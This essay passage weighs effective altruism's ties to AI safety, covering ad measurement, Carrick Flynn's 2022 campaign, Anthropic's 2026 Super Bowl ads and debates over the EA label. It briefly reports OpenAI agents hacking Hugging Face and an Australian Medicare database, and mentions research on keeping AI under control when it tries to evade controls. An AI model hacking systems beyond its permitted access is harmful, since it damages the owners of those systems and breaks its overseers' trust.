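Odene objects to judging ads by their immediate return for two reasons. First, the easiest way to improve the ratio of results to spending is to spend less and advertise only to the keenest customers, until the organisation has hardly any audience left. Second, the last ad a donor clicks gets the credit for everything that came before it. In his example, a donor first notices a charity in a campaign, talks to a friend about it, visits the website several times, and finally gives two years later after clicking a Facebook ad. The charity attributes the donation to the Facebook ad and cancels the earlier campaign. Roach (2020), a marketer whose work Odene draws on, calls the choice between long-term and short-term marketing a false one, because each makes the other work better.

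The second complaint is true of many ad reports, but an effective altruist can fairly reply that those reports apply the method badly. The method already includes asking who would have come anyway, and a charity that takes the platform's figures at face value has skipped that step. The 60/40 split is also weaker advice for a charity than for a soap company. 80,000 Hours describes the people it most wants to reach as "niche and unusual", so paying to be famous among everyone else could be a waste.

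Another problem is that anyone can claim B's missing 40 cents. Someone could defend a campaign that failed outright by saying that its benefits will come later. So the person who wants to run B should say in advance what she expects to happen and when. She could run the ads in some cities and not in others, then compare sign-ups from every source over the next two years. Odene accepts that awareness can be measured and suggests surveys asking whether people have heard of an organisation. User-Friendly sells this kind of work, which is a reason to run the test rather than dismiss the argument.

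It's also unclear whether EA organisations are obsessed with measurable ads. In *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*, Pitner (2025) complains instead that they put much of their outreach into press coverage, events and long articles that nobody measures, and neglect ordinary digital marketing. The two descriptions could fit different organisations, or different departments of the same one.

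Most of this argument depends on the unmeasured effect being positive. If B's ads irritate people, each of the million contacts does a little harm, and a campaign that only breaks even on measured results is a loss overall.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign in Oregon

A 2022 congressional race showed how large an unmeasured effect could get. Carrick Flynn, a 35-year-old political newcomer with a background in EA, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th District, with pandemic prevention as his first priority. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX had not yet collapsed, was the main donor to Protect Our Future, a political action committee (PAC) that could spend unlimited sums as long as it did not coordinate with the candidate.

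Someone who takes pandemics seriously might reasonably think that a member of Congress devoted to preventing them would be worth $1 billion to the world. That figure is invented, but if it were right, spending $11.4 million to support Flynn would be justified if it raised his chance of winning by a little over one percentage point.

Willamette Week (2022) put Protect Our Future's spending at $11.4 million, a record for one PAC backing a candidate in a House primary. The PAC spent about $10.5 million supporting Flynn and nearly $940,000 opposing his main rival, state representative Andrea Salinas. A second group, Justice Unites Us, spent another $846,000 on Flynn, although its stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics and Flynn is white. After the primary, Willamette Week reported that this money had also come from Protect Our Future, which brings the total to about $12.2 million.

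Well before then, the spending had become the main thing people discussed about Flynn. In April, when the total had passed $7 million, OPB (2022), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that "pretty much everyone" was wondering why a cryptocurrency billionaire cared so much about him. In early May, Willamette Week's *How Oregon's New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022) warned in its headline of rule by a "Distant Crypto Prince". Flynn himself joked about it. Grisales, reporting for NPR, quoted him describing a tweet he found hilarious, which showed him as the Manchurian Candidate, the film character controlled by a hidden power, with Bankman-Fried's head in the picture.

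The PAC responded to the tightening race by spending more. A few days before the vote, it paid $813,000 for an ad against Salinas, its first attack ad in any of the six races it had entered, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022). Flynn conceded on election night, when early returns reported by Willamette Week (2022) showed Salinas leading 41 percent to 19 percent.

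Flynn's defeat alone doesn't prove that the ads backfired. Few voters had heard of him before the campaign, and he would probably have won far fewer votes without the ads. Long shots also usually fail, even when they are worth taking. The millions spent later are much harder to defend. By then voters had seen plenty of Flynn, and each new ad also reminded them who was paying for it, which rival campaigns and reporters could use against him. A forecast that more ads would keep adding votes, only more slowly, left out the possibility that they could start losing votes.

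The campaign also harmed effective altruism's reputation outside Oregon. It introduced many political reporters to the movement as a billionaire's attempt to buy a seat in Congress, and the movement had little say in the matter. Protect Our Future did not have to account for this harm in its budget, because the harm would fall on the movement.

### Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements

Anthropic has many employees with ties to EA, so its advertising can look like another product of EA thinking. In February 2026 the company released four satirical commercials about advertising in AI chatbots, titled "Deception," "Betrayal," "Treachery," and "Violation" (Fortune, 2026). In them, chatbots posing as therapists and personal trainers interrupt their advice to pitch a product, and each commercial ends with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Two of them, one 30 seconds long and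 one 60, were for the Super Bowl, according to Cripps in *Anthropic Mocks ChatGPT Ads in Super Bowl Debut With Claude*.

OpenAI had started testing ads in a cheaper tier of ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's commercials "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of serving "an expensive product to rich people", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). His response gave the campaign several more days of free coverage. The marketing professor Scott Galloway saw the campaign as a direct shot at the market leader and a "seminal moment" in the contest between AI companies, according to *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

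The ads seem to have worked. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* estimates that downloads of the Claude app were 211 percent higher in the week of the game than in mid-January, while downloads of the rival apps it tracked were flat or falling. EMARKETER reports a 6.5 percent rise in visits to Claude's site. But Anthropic had also just released its Opus 4.6 model, and *Anthropic's Super Bowl ads mocking AI with ads* (Perez, 2026) attributes the rise to both the ads and the model. Nobody outside the company can say how much of it the ads caused.

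Ordinary commercial strategy explains nearly all of this. Anthropic was much less well known than OpenAI, and OpenAI had just done something many users dislike. At the 2025 price of $8 million per 30 seconds, airtime for the two spots would have cost about $24 million. A $20-a-month Claude subscription brings in $240 a year, so 100,000 extra subscribers who stayed for a year would cover the airtime, before the cost of running the model. The promise also cost Anthropic little. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that the company earned that revenue in the first half of 2026 with no advertising business to give up.

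The ads would have been a strange purchase for teaching people about AI risk. They were about sponsored chatbot answers and didn't mention catastrophe. By Abramovitch and Chen's measure, Super Bowl airtime buys perhaps a tenth as much useful attention per dollar as a good AI safety channel.

There is still an indirect EA argument for such ads. Someone at Anthropic might believe that a safety-minded company needs to be at the front of the industry to influence it, and that revenue pays for safety research. On that view, whatever sells the most subscriptions also does the most good. The argument may be sincere, but it would justify the same ad that a company interested only in profit would buy, so the ad isn't evidence that the argument motivated it. Anthropic's legal form also leaves the motive unclear. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders'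 financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term good, but a board can meet that duty and still buy ads purely to win customers.

Internal budget papers would be much better evidence. If the marketing team based its budget on the cost of winning a customer and the revenue each customer brings, it was following ordinary business practice. An EA-minded team would also have estimated the campaign's effect on the world, such as a change in how the public or rival companies treat AI safety, and compared the $24 million with spending it on research or grants. It would have asked whether mocking a competitor might make later cooperation on safety harder, and included that risk in its estimate.

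The strongest evidence would be a choice that cost Anthropic money, such as dropping a profitable campaign because it misled people, or paying for one that informed them but sold nothing. There should be many chances to look for such a choice, since Meio & Mensagem's *Orçamento publicitário da Anthropic dispara pré-IPO* (2026) cites projections that the company will spend more than $1 billion on advertising in 2026.

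## The case that the label harms AI safety

Some of the people who most want AI to be safe wish the field had never become known as an effective altruist cause. Many of them agree with effective altruists about the danger, but they object that people who hear about AI risk through EA also hear about FTX, shrimp welfare and a good deal of moral philosophy, even though the argument for AI safety depends on none of them.

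The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, wants people to present preventing human extinction by AI as a "broadly agreeable and understandable cause area" that does not depend on EA or longtermism. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* says EA "shoots itself in the foot" by opening its pitch with what people owe to future generations. Ordinary self-interest is enough reason to want to prevent extinction. A 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone means about 3.4 million American deaths in expectation, so a senator who accepted that figure would have reason to act even if she cared only about Americans alive today.

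The label does harm only if it changes someone's decision. A voter who has never heard of EA won't hold it against an AI bill, and a lobbyist whose job is to stop the bill would oppose it anyway. The label could matter to people in between, such as a wavering legislator, a journalist deciding whom to quote, or an engineer considering a job. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, says it is now "very hard to disentangle" the public's idea of AI safety from EA. If so, AI safety groups share EA's reputation even if they have no connection to the movement.

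### The FTX scandal

*A note on effective altruism et al* says that when its author mentions EA in conversation, people immediately reply "oh so you should rob a bank, or be SBF" (Sam Bankman-Fried).

Opponents of SB 1047 made the same connection in 2024. This California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. *The past and future of AI safety* quotes an article in which its author opposed the bill and called the AI safety movement "heavily backed by billionaires like Sam Bankman-Fried". Bankman-Fried was in jail by then and had no say in what the bill required.

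The FTX scandal would matter here only if some legislators treated Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud as evidence about the bill and would otherwise have supported it. There is little sign of this. The legislature passed SB 1047, and when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, he publicly objected to its focus on the largest models. He may have had other reasons, but nobody has shown that FTX was one of them.

If people think of an AI safety researcher as an effective altruist, they may bring up Bankman-Fried even if she never received money from FTX. Defenders of the label can also say, correctly, that any AI safety group that took FTX money would have had to answer for it under any name, but this researcher took none and has nothing to answer for.

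### Unusual causes and ordinary rules

A rule that AI companies must report serious accidents would resemble those airlines already follow, but it may seem stranger when the person proposing it belongs to a movement known for worrying about shrimp. Sankar (2026) uses this association in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay about who should control AI, by telling readers that EA considers shrimp welfare "an urgent priority". Shrimp welfare has no bearing on AI policy, but mentioning it may make readers less patient with the arguments that follow.

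Effective altruists know that people can misread their ideas. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". Masley, who helped build the EA network in Washington, writes in *3 thoughts on effective altruist comms* (2026) that the ideas look "completely insane" to people who see the odd conclusions without the reasoning.

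Association with EA can only hurt a proposal that would have seemed reasonable without it, as accident reporting probably would. Many people find the claim that a superintelligent machine may kill everyone bizarre whoever makes it. Greenwood's satire, for instance, targets the focus on extinction, so AI safety groups would not escape it by dropping the EA label. Greenwood wants AI policy to come from the equivalent of aviation safety experts "in sensible khaki pants", who would deal with everyday dangers such as scams, and complains that such people are now often unemployed and sidelined.

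### Losing one political side

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and raises money to deflect it, but she also tweets constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people start to wonder how worried she can be about the asteroid. The essay calls such side opinions "hobby politics" and argues that they reduce the credibility of everyone in AI safety.

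The EA label has a similar effect, because people associate anyone who carries it with a set of other opinions. Most effective altruists are on the left, and according to the essay, AI safety is already starting to look "kind of left-coded". The label isn't popular on the left either. A former Biden official quoted by Transformer said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while in Washington "on the left they think EAs are the devil".

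How much harm a partisan reputation does depends on whose votes a law needs. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of the 100 votes, and neither party has held 60 seats since 2010. A federal AI law therefore needs support from both parties, and losing even a few senators could defeat it. In a state where one party controls the government, a partisan reputation does less harm and might help.

The record suggests the label is not a complete barrier to Republican concern about AI. In a reply to a commenter, the essay's author lists prominent Republicans who worry about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. They reached that position despite years of news coverage linking AI safety to EA. The commenter thinks the real mistake was avoiding the left, because safety-minded people then joined AI companies instead of opposing them from outside. Regulating technology companies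 also sounds left-wing to many people, even without the EA label. The label probably makes it harder to recruit more Republicans, but it is only one of several obstacles.

### Suspicion of a hidden agenda

Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* quotes the researcher Mollie Gleiberman, who says EA's work on global poverty was "merely a stepping stone" towards transhumanism, the use of technology to transform human beings. By this account, books and newspaper articles focused on the poor, while insiders discussed existential risk among themselves. Someone who believes this will suspect that even a modest proposal, such as a rule about accident reports, is the first step in an undisclosed plan.

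People inside AI safety have similar worries. Transformer describes a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts on the community's biggest mistakes. One respondent, Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the field relied too heavily on fundraising and back-room deals. He said outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust its stated motives, since these tend to produce the same results as "deliberate power-seeking". Another, Daniel Filan, compared the AI companies to oil giants, saying that if people terrified of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, an observer might think something was going wrong. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, also thinks the movement has grown too close to AI companies, and wants "humanists to take the lead".

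Removing the label would help only if listeners then trusted the same people more, which is doubtful. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It also describes researchers, grantmakers and AI company staff who share offices, friends and sometimes homes. Critics can easily find these ties, and a group that stops mentioning EA but keeps its EA funder may seem to be hiding something. Ngo's complaint was about how the field behaves, so it would apply equally under another name.

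### People who don't feel the field is for them

Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be wary of researchers focused on existential risk, as people are of someone trying to convert them to a religion. A computer scientist might be happy to spend years making AI systems harder to trick but not want to join something that looks like a faith. *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement* argues that treating the work as charity also makes people uneasy about paying well for it, which puts off talented people who would do it for a good salary.

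The label "effective altruism" can also keep people away because it doesn't mention AI safety. A commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* met someone at the 2023 EA Global conference in London who had already completed an AI safety fellowship, but hadn't realised the conference would cover AI safety until somebody suggested going.

Others point to who is missing from the field. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for AI safety video creators, asked Transformer how people making decisions without anyone like him in the room would know how he feels. He was talking about race and geography more than about EA, though EA's membership makes the problem worse. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) warns that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to the subject from other directions, and its literature review found a great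 deal of practical safety research on current systems. A group that dropped every reference to EA could still put those researchers off by talking only about extinction.

This loss matters if the people who stay away would otherwise have joined and been useful. The field does not lack applicants overall. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, rose roughly 20-fold in three years, according to Transformer, and getting in is now almost as hard as getting into Harvard. But those applicants are people the label did not put off, and a field with thousands of keen young researchers could still be short of union organisers, insurance lawyers and engineers with 20 years of experience in chemical plant safety.

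### A field of its own

The usual remedy is to make AI safety independent of effective altruism. In public health, a Catholic nurse, a utilitarian economist and a father who doesn't want his children to catch measles can all support a vaccination campaign without first agreeing about ethics. AI safety could work the same way if it had its own funders, training programmes, conferences and professional standards, and if its arguments began with dangers that almost everyone already cares about.

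*Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* proposes, roughly, that AI safety grow among AI researchers and engineers while EA develops separately, both as a movement and in other causes. EA would then be a small part of AI safety, as it already is of global health. One commenter estimated that EA spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, equal to about 0.6 percent of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health worldwide. If EA disappeared, most global health work would continue much as before, but AI safety would lose many of its main funders.

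Some people want the separation for EA's sake. Another commenter, who works on global health, asked the organisers of an EA conference in Boston whether it was worth attending. The organisers estimated that about 10 percent of attendees would be focused on global health and development. The commenter found this encouraging, but would have had doubts at half that figure.

AI safety has already partly separated from effective altruism (EA). William MacAskill writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that AI safety has become a field with its own institutions, and that AI safety groups are often displacing EA groups on university campuses. Olvera writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many newcomers join because they care about AI, not because of EA. Most people she knows in the field work on areas like computer chips, cybersecurity and export controls,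 and many of them would rather not be called "AI safety" either.

Funding is the hardest part of AI safety to separate from EA. Transformer says US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research (making AI systems act in accordance with human values), so most non-profits depend on donors who are worried about advanced AI and often have strong ties to EA. Transformer, which published both of the critical articles about AI safety's insularity, discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Until governments, universities or insurers pay for much more of the work, critics who trace its funding will keep finding the same few donors.

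A separate field could also become just as closed as EA. Many AI safety researchers already publish on LessWrong and socialise mainly with one another, and leaving EA would not require them to change either habit. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours argues in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* that work on AI still benefits from EA's ideas and community. If she is right, a complete break would also do AI safety some harm.

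### Keeping the ideas without vouching for the people

Masley suggests a more limited separation, in which people explain EA's ideas openly without endorsing the EA community or anyone in it. He says he can talk at length about the philosopher Hilary Putnam or the usefulness of markets without promising that people who like Putnam or markets are safe or trustworthy. Similarly, an AI researcher could say she chose her work because it was important and neglected, credit effective altruists with the idea, and feel no duty to defend Bankman-Fried.

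This approach deals fairly well with scandals, and it is more honest than pretending the influence never existed. It helps less with strange conclusions, such as concern for shrimp, because they come from EA's ideas rather than its community. Listeners may also ignore the distinction, since, as Masley admits, people use "EA" for both the ideas and the community. He wants to keep the name as a "useful bridge" to EA's ideas because he is trying to help them spread. Someone who cares only about AI safety may not need that bridge.

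### Would opponents attack any label?

The strongest objection to changing the label is that opponents of AI regulation would attack the new one too. Nolan and Forlini describe the attacks on EA as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. Someone with that aim would have the same reason to attack any group that seemed likely to get a law passed.

There is good evidence that critics would attack AI safety even without the EA label. They already attack "AI safety" by name, as in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026). A Townhall column treats EA as only the latest formula from self-righteous elites, after public health, environmentalism and social justice. The column includes public health even though that field is supposed to be the model of one that doesn't depend on a single philosophy.

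Climate change is the most worrying precedent. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* points out that climate campaigners could appeal to people's concern for their children and for polar bears, but industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes and drilling limits still spent decades and billions of dollars turning the subject into a left-wing cause. MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion about EA, which has angered the left over its billionaires, the right over SB 1047, and the technology industry over the brief firing of Sam Altman at OpenAI. He thinks EA will be controversial whatever it does, so it should stop worrying about its brand and argue for what it believes.

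This evidence shows that the attacks would continue without the EA label, but they might be less effective. As an invented example, suppose that calling an AI bill's supporters effective altruists scares off ten of 100 undecided legislators, while calling them doomers scares off six. The EA label then loses the bill four more votes. The label plausibly gives opponents more to attack than most labels would, because it is associated with a convicted fraudster and a shrimp charity. The climate essay expects opponents to try to polarise AI safety, so it advises campaigners not to give them needless material for attacks. One commenter on the essay doubts that polarisation is inevitable, noting that about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support action on climate change.

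The objection is much stronger against people who only rename themselves. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic altruism* (2026) observes that many effective altruists renounced the name after the movement's scandals, but still criticises them as effective altruists. A person with ten years of EA grants and conferences behind her will probably be criticised in the same way. It is harder to convincingly apply the label to a retired air-crash investigator or a Baptist pastor with no ties to the movement. Bringing in more people like them would help AI safety more than persuading existing members to rename themselves.

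Gabriel Alfour, who designed a campaign for the advocacy group ControlAI, thinks people in this debate overrate respectability. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says most ordinary people and policymakers have never heard of the extinction risks, so the first job is to tell them. A legislator who has heard of neither superintelligence nor EA can't be avoiding the subject of superintelligence because of its association with EA. This argument was stronger in February 2026, when he made it, than by September, when several senior US officials were denouncing EA in public.

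## The case for keeping the effective altruism label

Matt Reardon, a former career adviser at 80,000 Hours, predicted in March 2026 that the movement's flag would soon fly "high and proud" again. He thinks effective altruists lost their nerve after FTX collapsed, although they had little to be ashamed of.

People who want to keep the label tend to make three claims. They say that effective altruists deserve credit for taking AI risk seriously when almost nobody else would fund work on it, that AI safety still needs EA's habits of thought, and that people who hide a link to EA lose more trust than they would by disclosing it. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

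### What EA money paid for

The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the world spent about $9 million on AI safety in 2017. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists alone spent about $40 million in 2019. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest donor since then. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

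Effective altruism's share of AI safety funding depends heavily on what counts as AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* counts only work on risks from advanced AI. For 2024 it lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Jaan Tallinn's money), and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small EA grants. Open Philanthropy gave nearly four-fifths of the three funders' combined total.

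A broader count for the same year gives a much lower share. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety and security in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for the latter. For later years, *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 11 funders, using best guesses and probably counting some money twice.

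| Year and count | Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, three funders | $64 million | $81 million | 79% |
| 2024, all AI safety and security philanthropy | $168 million | $450–750 million | 22–37% |
| 2025, listed funders | $400 million | About $550 million | Just over 70% |
| 2026, listed funders (expected) | $1 billion | About $1.8 billion | 56% |

These totals leave out most of what AI companies and governments themselves spend on safety. Even so, the last two rows suggest that the field is becoming a little less dependent on EA donors. The OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, neither of which grew out of EA, account for about 15 percent of the money expected in 2026, up from about 2 percent in 2025.

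Some of the AI safety work that Coefficient Giving funded is now standard. It helped Percy Liang at Stanford create Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release. Redwood Research, another grantee, developed ways to keep an AI system under control even if it tries to get around them, and the UK AI Security Institute now works on the same problem. BlueDot Impact has taught online AI safety courses to more than 4,500 people. The funder picked these successes itself, but they aren't trivial. It also admits that it was slow to act on its view that technical safety work was becoming more useful as AI improved.

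### How much would have happened anyway

Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who was at first put off by EA's turn to AI, told AFP that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously", according to eNCA. One way to test this claim is to ask how much attention AI risk would have received without EA, just as GiveWell asks how many bed nets would have been distributed without the money.

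AI safety would have had some researchers and funders without effective altruism. Nick Bostrom's institute and the one that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were studying the problem before EA took it up. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, $10 million in 2015, more than the whole field spent in 2017, and the institute received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021. Recent AI systems have also made the danger much easier to believe in. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) cites OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare database as proof that effective altruists were right to warn a decade ago that AI might not do what people want. That is a good reason to give them credit, but a health minister whose database had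 been hacked would be worried even without their warning.

The claim is much more convincing for the years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Governments gave the field very little funding then, and they still relied on EA donors for a while afterwards. When the US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on AI safety for 2023 and 2024, $5 million of the money came from Open Philanthropy.

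A late start can matter for a long time. Suppose a field doubles in size every year. If it starts three years late, it will be an eighth of the size it would have been, unless it grows faster to catch up. Funding can increase quickly. Twelve days after its first conversation with the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute for mathematicians. Experience takes longer to build, and a researcher who started in 2018 had more than four years of it when ChatGPT appeared.

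Without EA, AI safety would probably have started growing later and had far fewer experienced people when the rest of the world became interested. It is less clear whether all the early spending helped, since it included the 2017 grant to OpenAI.

A good record doesn't show that the name is useful now, and Coefficient Giving, the field's largest EA funder, has given some evidence that it isn't. It says it can typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar it spends on AI safety for its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. This is partly because other donors can fund groups that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation can't or won't, and partly because policy groups do better with funders who suit their audience, such as openly right-of-centre donors for a right-of-centre group.

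### The tasks that may still need EA

William MacAskill and Arden Koehler, who directs 80,000 Hours' web programme, wrote memos on EA's future for a 2025 meeting of EA leaders. Both think the growth of AI safety has made EA's way of thinking more useful.

In an essay published that October, MacAskill argues that EA should keep working on global health, animal welfare and effective giving, but also help make the transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. By AGI he means, roughly, AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a human expert, at lower cost. He rejects two common views, that EA did its job by spotting AI risk early and can now fade away, and that it should return to its earlier causes alone.

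MacAskill argues that "AI safety" as people normally use the term leaves out much of what could go wrong. Even if engineers learn to make AI systems obey, a small group could use obedient systems to seize a country. People also need to work out what character AI models should have, whether the models themselves can be harmed, how to stop them from manipulating public debate, and who can claim resources in space. He would like about 15 percent of effective altruists to work mainly on such problems for now, rising to 30 percent or more.

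MacAskill's case for using effective altruists is partly about incentives. He estimates that a technical safety researcher at some AI companies can start on about $1 million a year, including shares, while someone who wants to prevent AI-assisted coups will find almost no training programmes and much lower pay. He argues that the work therefore needs people who will take on a problem because it is large and neglected, and drop it if they turn out to be wrong. He admits that these areas can't absorb many people yet, and compares them to work on AI takeover in about 2014.

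He is less persuasive when he says people with an EA background also do better work within ordinary AI safety. Most of his examples are confidential, so he quotes a colleague's list of prominent people who have posted on the EA Forum and are at least "EA-adjacent". The list is impressive, but it doesn't show how many effective altruists tried and failed, or how outsiders with the same opportunities did. It also includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on AI safety before the movement existed.

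Koehler's memo, which gives her own views and not those of 80,000 Hours, starts from how little people know about how to make AI go well. She compares this work to a start-up still trying out products, though many people treat it as a factory that only needs more workers. If nobody knows which projects will help, the field needs people who can keep rethinking their plans. She accepts that some areas, such as policy on computer chips, have become clearer. But researchers have only recently started to take AI-assisted power grabs seriously, and there may be other problems of that size that nobody has noticed yet.

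She also thinks the field needs people who openly argue about right and wrong. Ordinary moral rules work well in familiar situations, but they don't settle whether an AI system should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win a race to AGI. Money and status will also tempt people to do whatever suits their employer, and a community that admires doing the right thing can help them resist.

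Koehler looked for other groups that could fill this role. Rationalists are flexible thinkers, but she thinks they care more about reasoning well than about doing good. People in the professional AI safety field concentrate on concrete tasks and seem to her less inclined to keep questioning their goals. The School for Moral Ambition, a newer movement associated with the Dutch writer Rutger Bregman, is openly moral but hadn't focused on AI. Starting a new movement would take time and probably fail, so she would rather use the one that exists.

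One anonymous reader of her memo doubted that teaching EA concepts changes people very much, and thought the concepts mainly attract people who already think roughly that way and help them find one another. If that's right, the name is useful because such people need something to search for.

EA may also have lost some of the flexibility that Koehler values. A commenter on Reardon's post who works outside AI doubted that a movement could be stable if it trusted its methods more than its conclusions but treated AI safety as a settled conclusion. The commenter's example was Forethought, a research group MacAskill helps lead, which used to fund doctoral students from many fields to study how to use scarce resources well and now studies the transition to superintelligent AI. People who doubt that AI should come first get less out of EA events than they used to, so they gradually leave, and the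 movement loses the people most likely to notice if it has made a mistake. MacAskill worries that movements in general can hold positions that become too hard to change, and gives environmentalists' opposition to nuclear power as an example.

### Forgetting what the work is for

Reardon made a related complaint in an earlier essay about people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. He accepts that many of them have good reasons, but he worries that they will start to treat AI safety as the goal, though they chose it as a means of doing good.

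Reardon illustrates this with a lightly fictionalised retreat run by a local EA group that has taken a neutral name. Only three or four of the 25 attendees are vegetarian or vegan, while he would once have expected about 70 percent. After a talk on earning to give, he expects tough questions about which charities work best, but people ask whether any charities work at all, and a few seem offended. He also says he has met people who finished BlueDot's AI safety course apparently unaware that some researchers fear human extinction.

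Reardon compares the danger to a career in politics. A young idealist makes compromises to gain influence, and by the time she has it, she has forgotten what she wanted it for. An AI policy group might likewise work on uncontroversial problems to build its reputation, then keep working on them because that's what its staff know how to do and its partners expect.

A commenter explained how an organisation's priorities could drift without anyone changing their mind. The organisation hires outsiders for their contacts and expertise, and they shift its priorities slightly. The employees who care most about preventing extinction dislike the change and leave, and the next round of hiring shifts the priorities further. Suppose a group starts with 20 people who joined to prevent extinction, and each year it loses three of them and hires ten people who join for other reasons. After three years, 11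 of its 41 employees are from the original group. If a good opportunity to reduce the risk of extinction came up then, the staff might well vote against pursuing it.

The newcomers could be right. A cybersecurity expert may know better than the original staff what would prevent a disaster. But someone still has to ask whether the group's projects are doing more good than the alternatives, and Reardon worries that people in AI safety will stop asking if they treat the question as embarrassing. He suggests that they occasionally make themselves look at factory farming and explain why their own project matters more. An organisation could do a version of this every year without calling itself EA.

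### What silence costs

The argument about trust mostly concerns people who came to AI safety through EA and would rather not mention it. Someone who asks about their EA past usually knows part of the answer already, so a vague reply hides little and makes an ordinary fact look like a secret.

Dossier already describes campaigners who recruit conservatives to support AI rules that EA-funded institutions would then write and enforce, and says the campaigners use "safety" as a polite word for censorship. Openness about EA funding wouldn't satisfy critics like this, but it would make the funding uninteresting to reporters, who can't expose a grant that the group lists on its home page.

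*On owning our EA affiliation* argues that people who stay quiet about their ties to EA are free-riding, because they benefit from the movement and leave others to defend it. It argues that people should acknowledge an affiliation, meaning that EA has influenced them, without making it part of their identity. Its author had missed out on a job partly because of an open connection to EA, but still preferred being honest about it to getting the job.

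Being open about EA looks to me like a coordination problem. Suppose someone loses ten points by being open if she is the only one in her office, but one point if most of her colleagues are open too. Either way, she gains three points from never having to dodge the question. She then ends up seven points worse off if she goes first and two points better off if she joins a crowd. A whole office can therefore stay silent even though everyone in it would be better off if they all spoke up. A few prominent people can help by going first, because they can bear the loss. Nanda did this in *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, where he wrote that he was still an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent", and that he was extremely against embezzling billions of dollars.

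MacAskill wants more of the movement's older members to do the same, and thinks that even two podcasts or blog posts a year from each would make a noticeable difference. A commenter on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* partly blames the decline of EA's reputation on individuals' cautious reactions to FTX, which protected them but harmed the movement.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. A junior congressional aide who is open about ties to effective altruism may lose a job and gain nothing from the movement's better reputation. It's also much easier to show that evasive answers look bad than that volunteering those ties earns trust from people who hadn't thought to ask.

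### Explaining EA in the autumn of 2026

A wave of attacks on effective altruism by US officials in September 2026 tested this approach. Nolan and Forlini wondered whether the attacks would neutralise the movement or give it its biggest platform yet. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism hoped for the latter. He told AFP that people were now curious about the movement, so it should open up rather than retreat, and said of its recovery since FTX that "we're on an up right now", according to eNCA. He cited attendance at the October conference in New York, which is a good sign of enthusiasm among members but little evidence of how others see the movement.

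Robinson also said it would be false to claim that "EA is AI safety". A year earlier, MacAskill had complained that EA's communications staff played down the movement's focus on AI. The spending figures support Robinson, but a newcomer who hears about bed nets first and AI later may feel that someone left out the important part.

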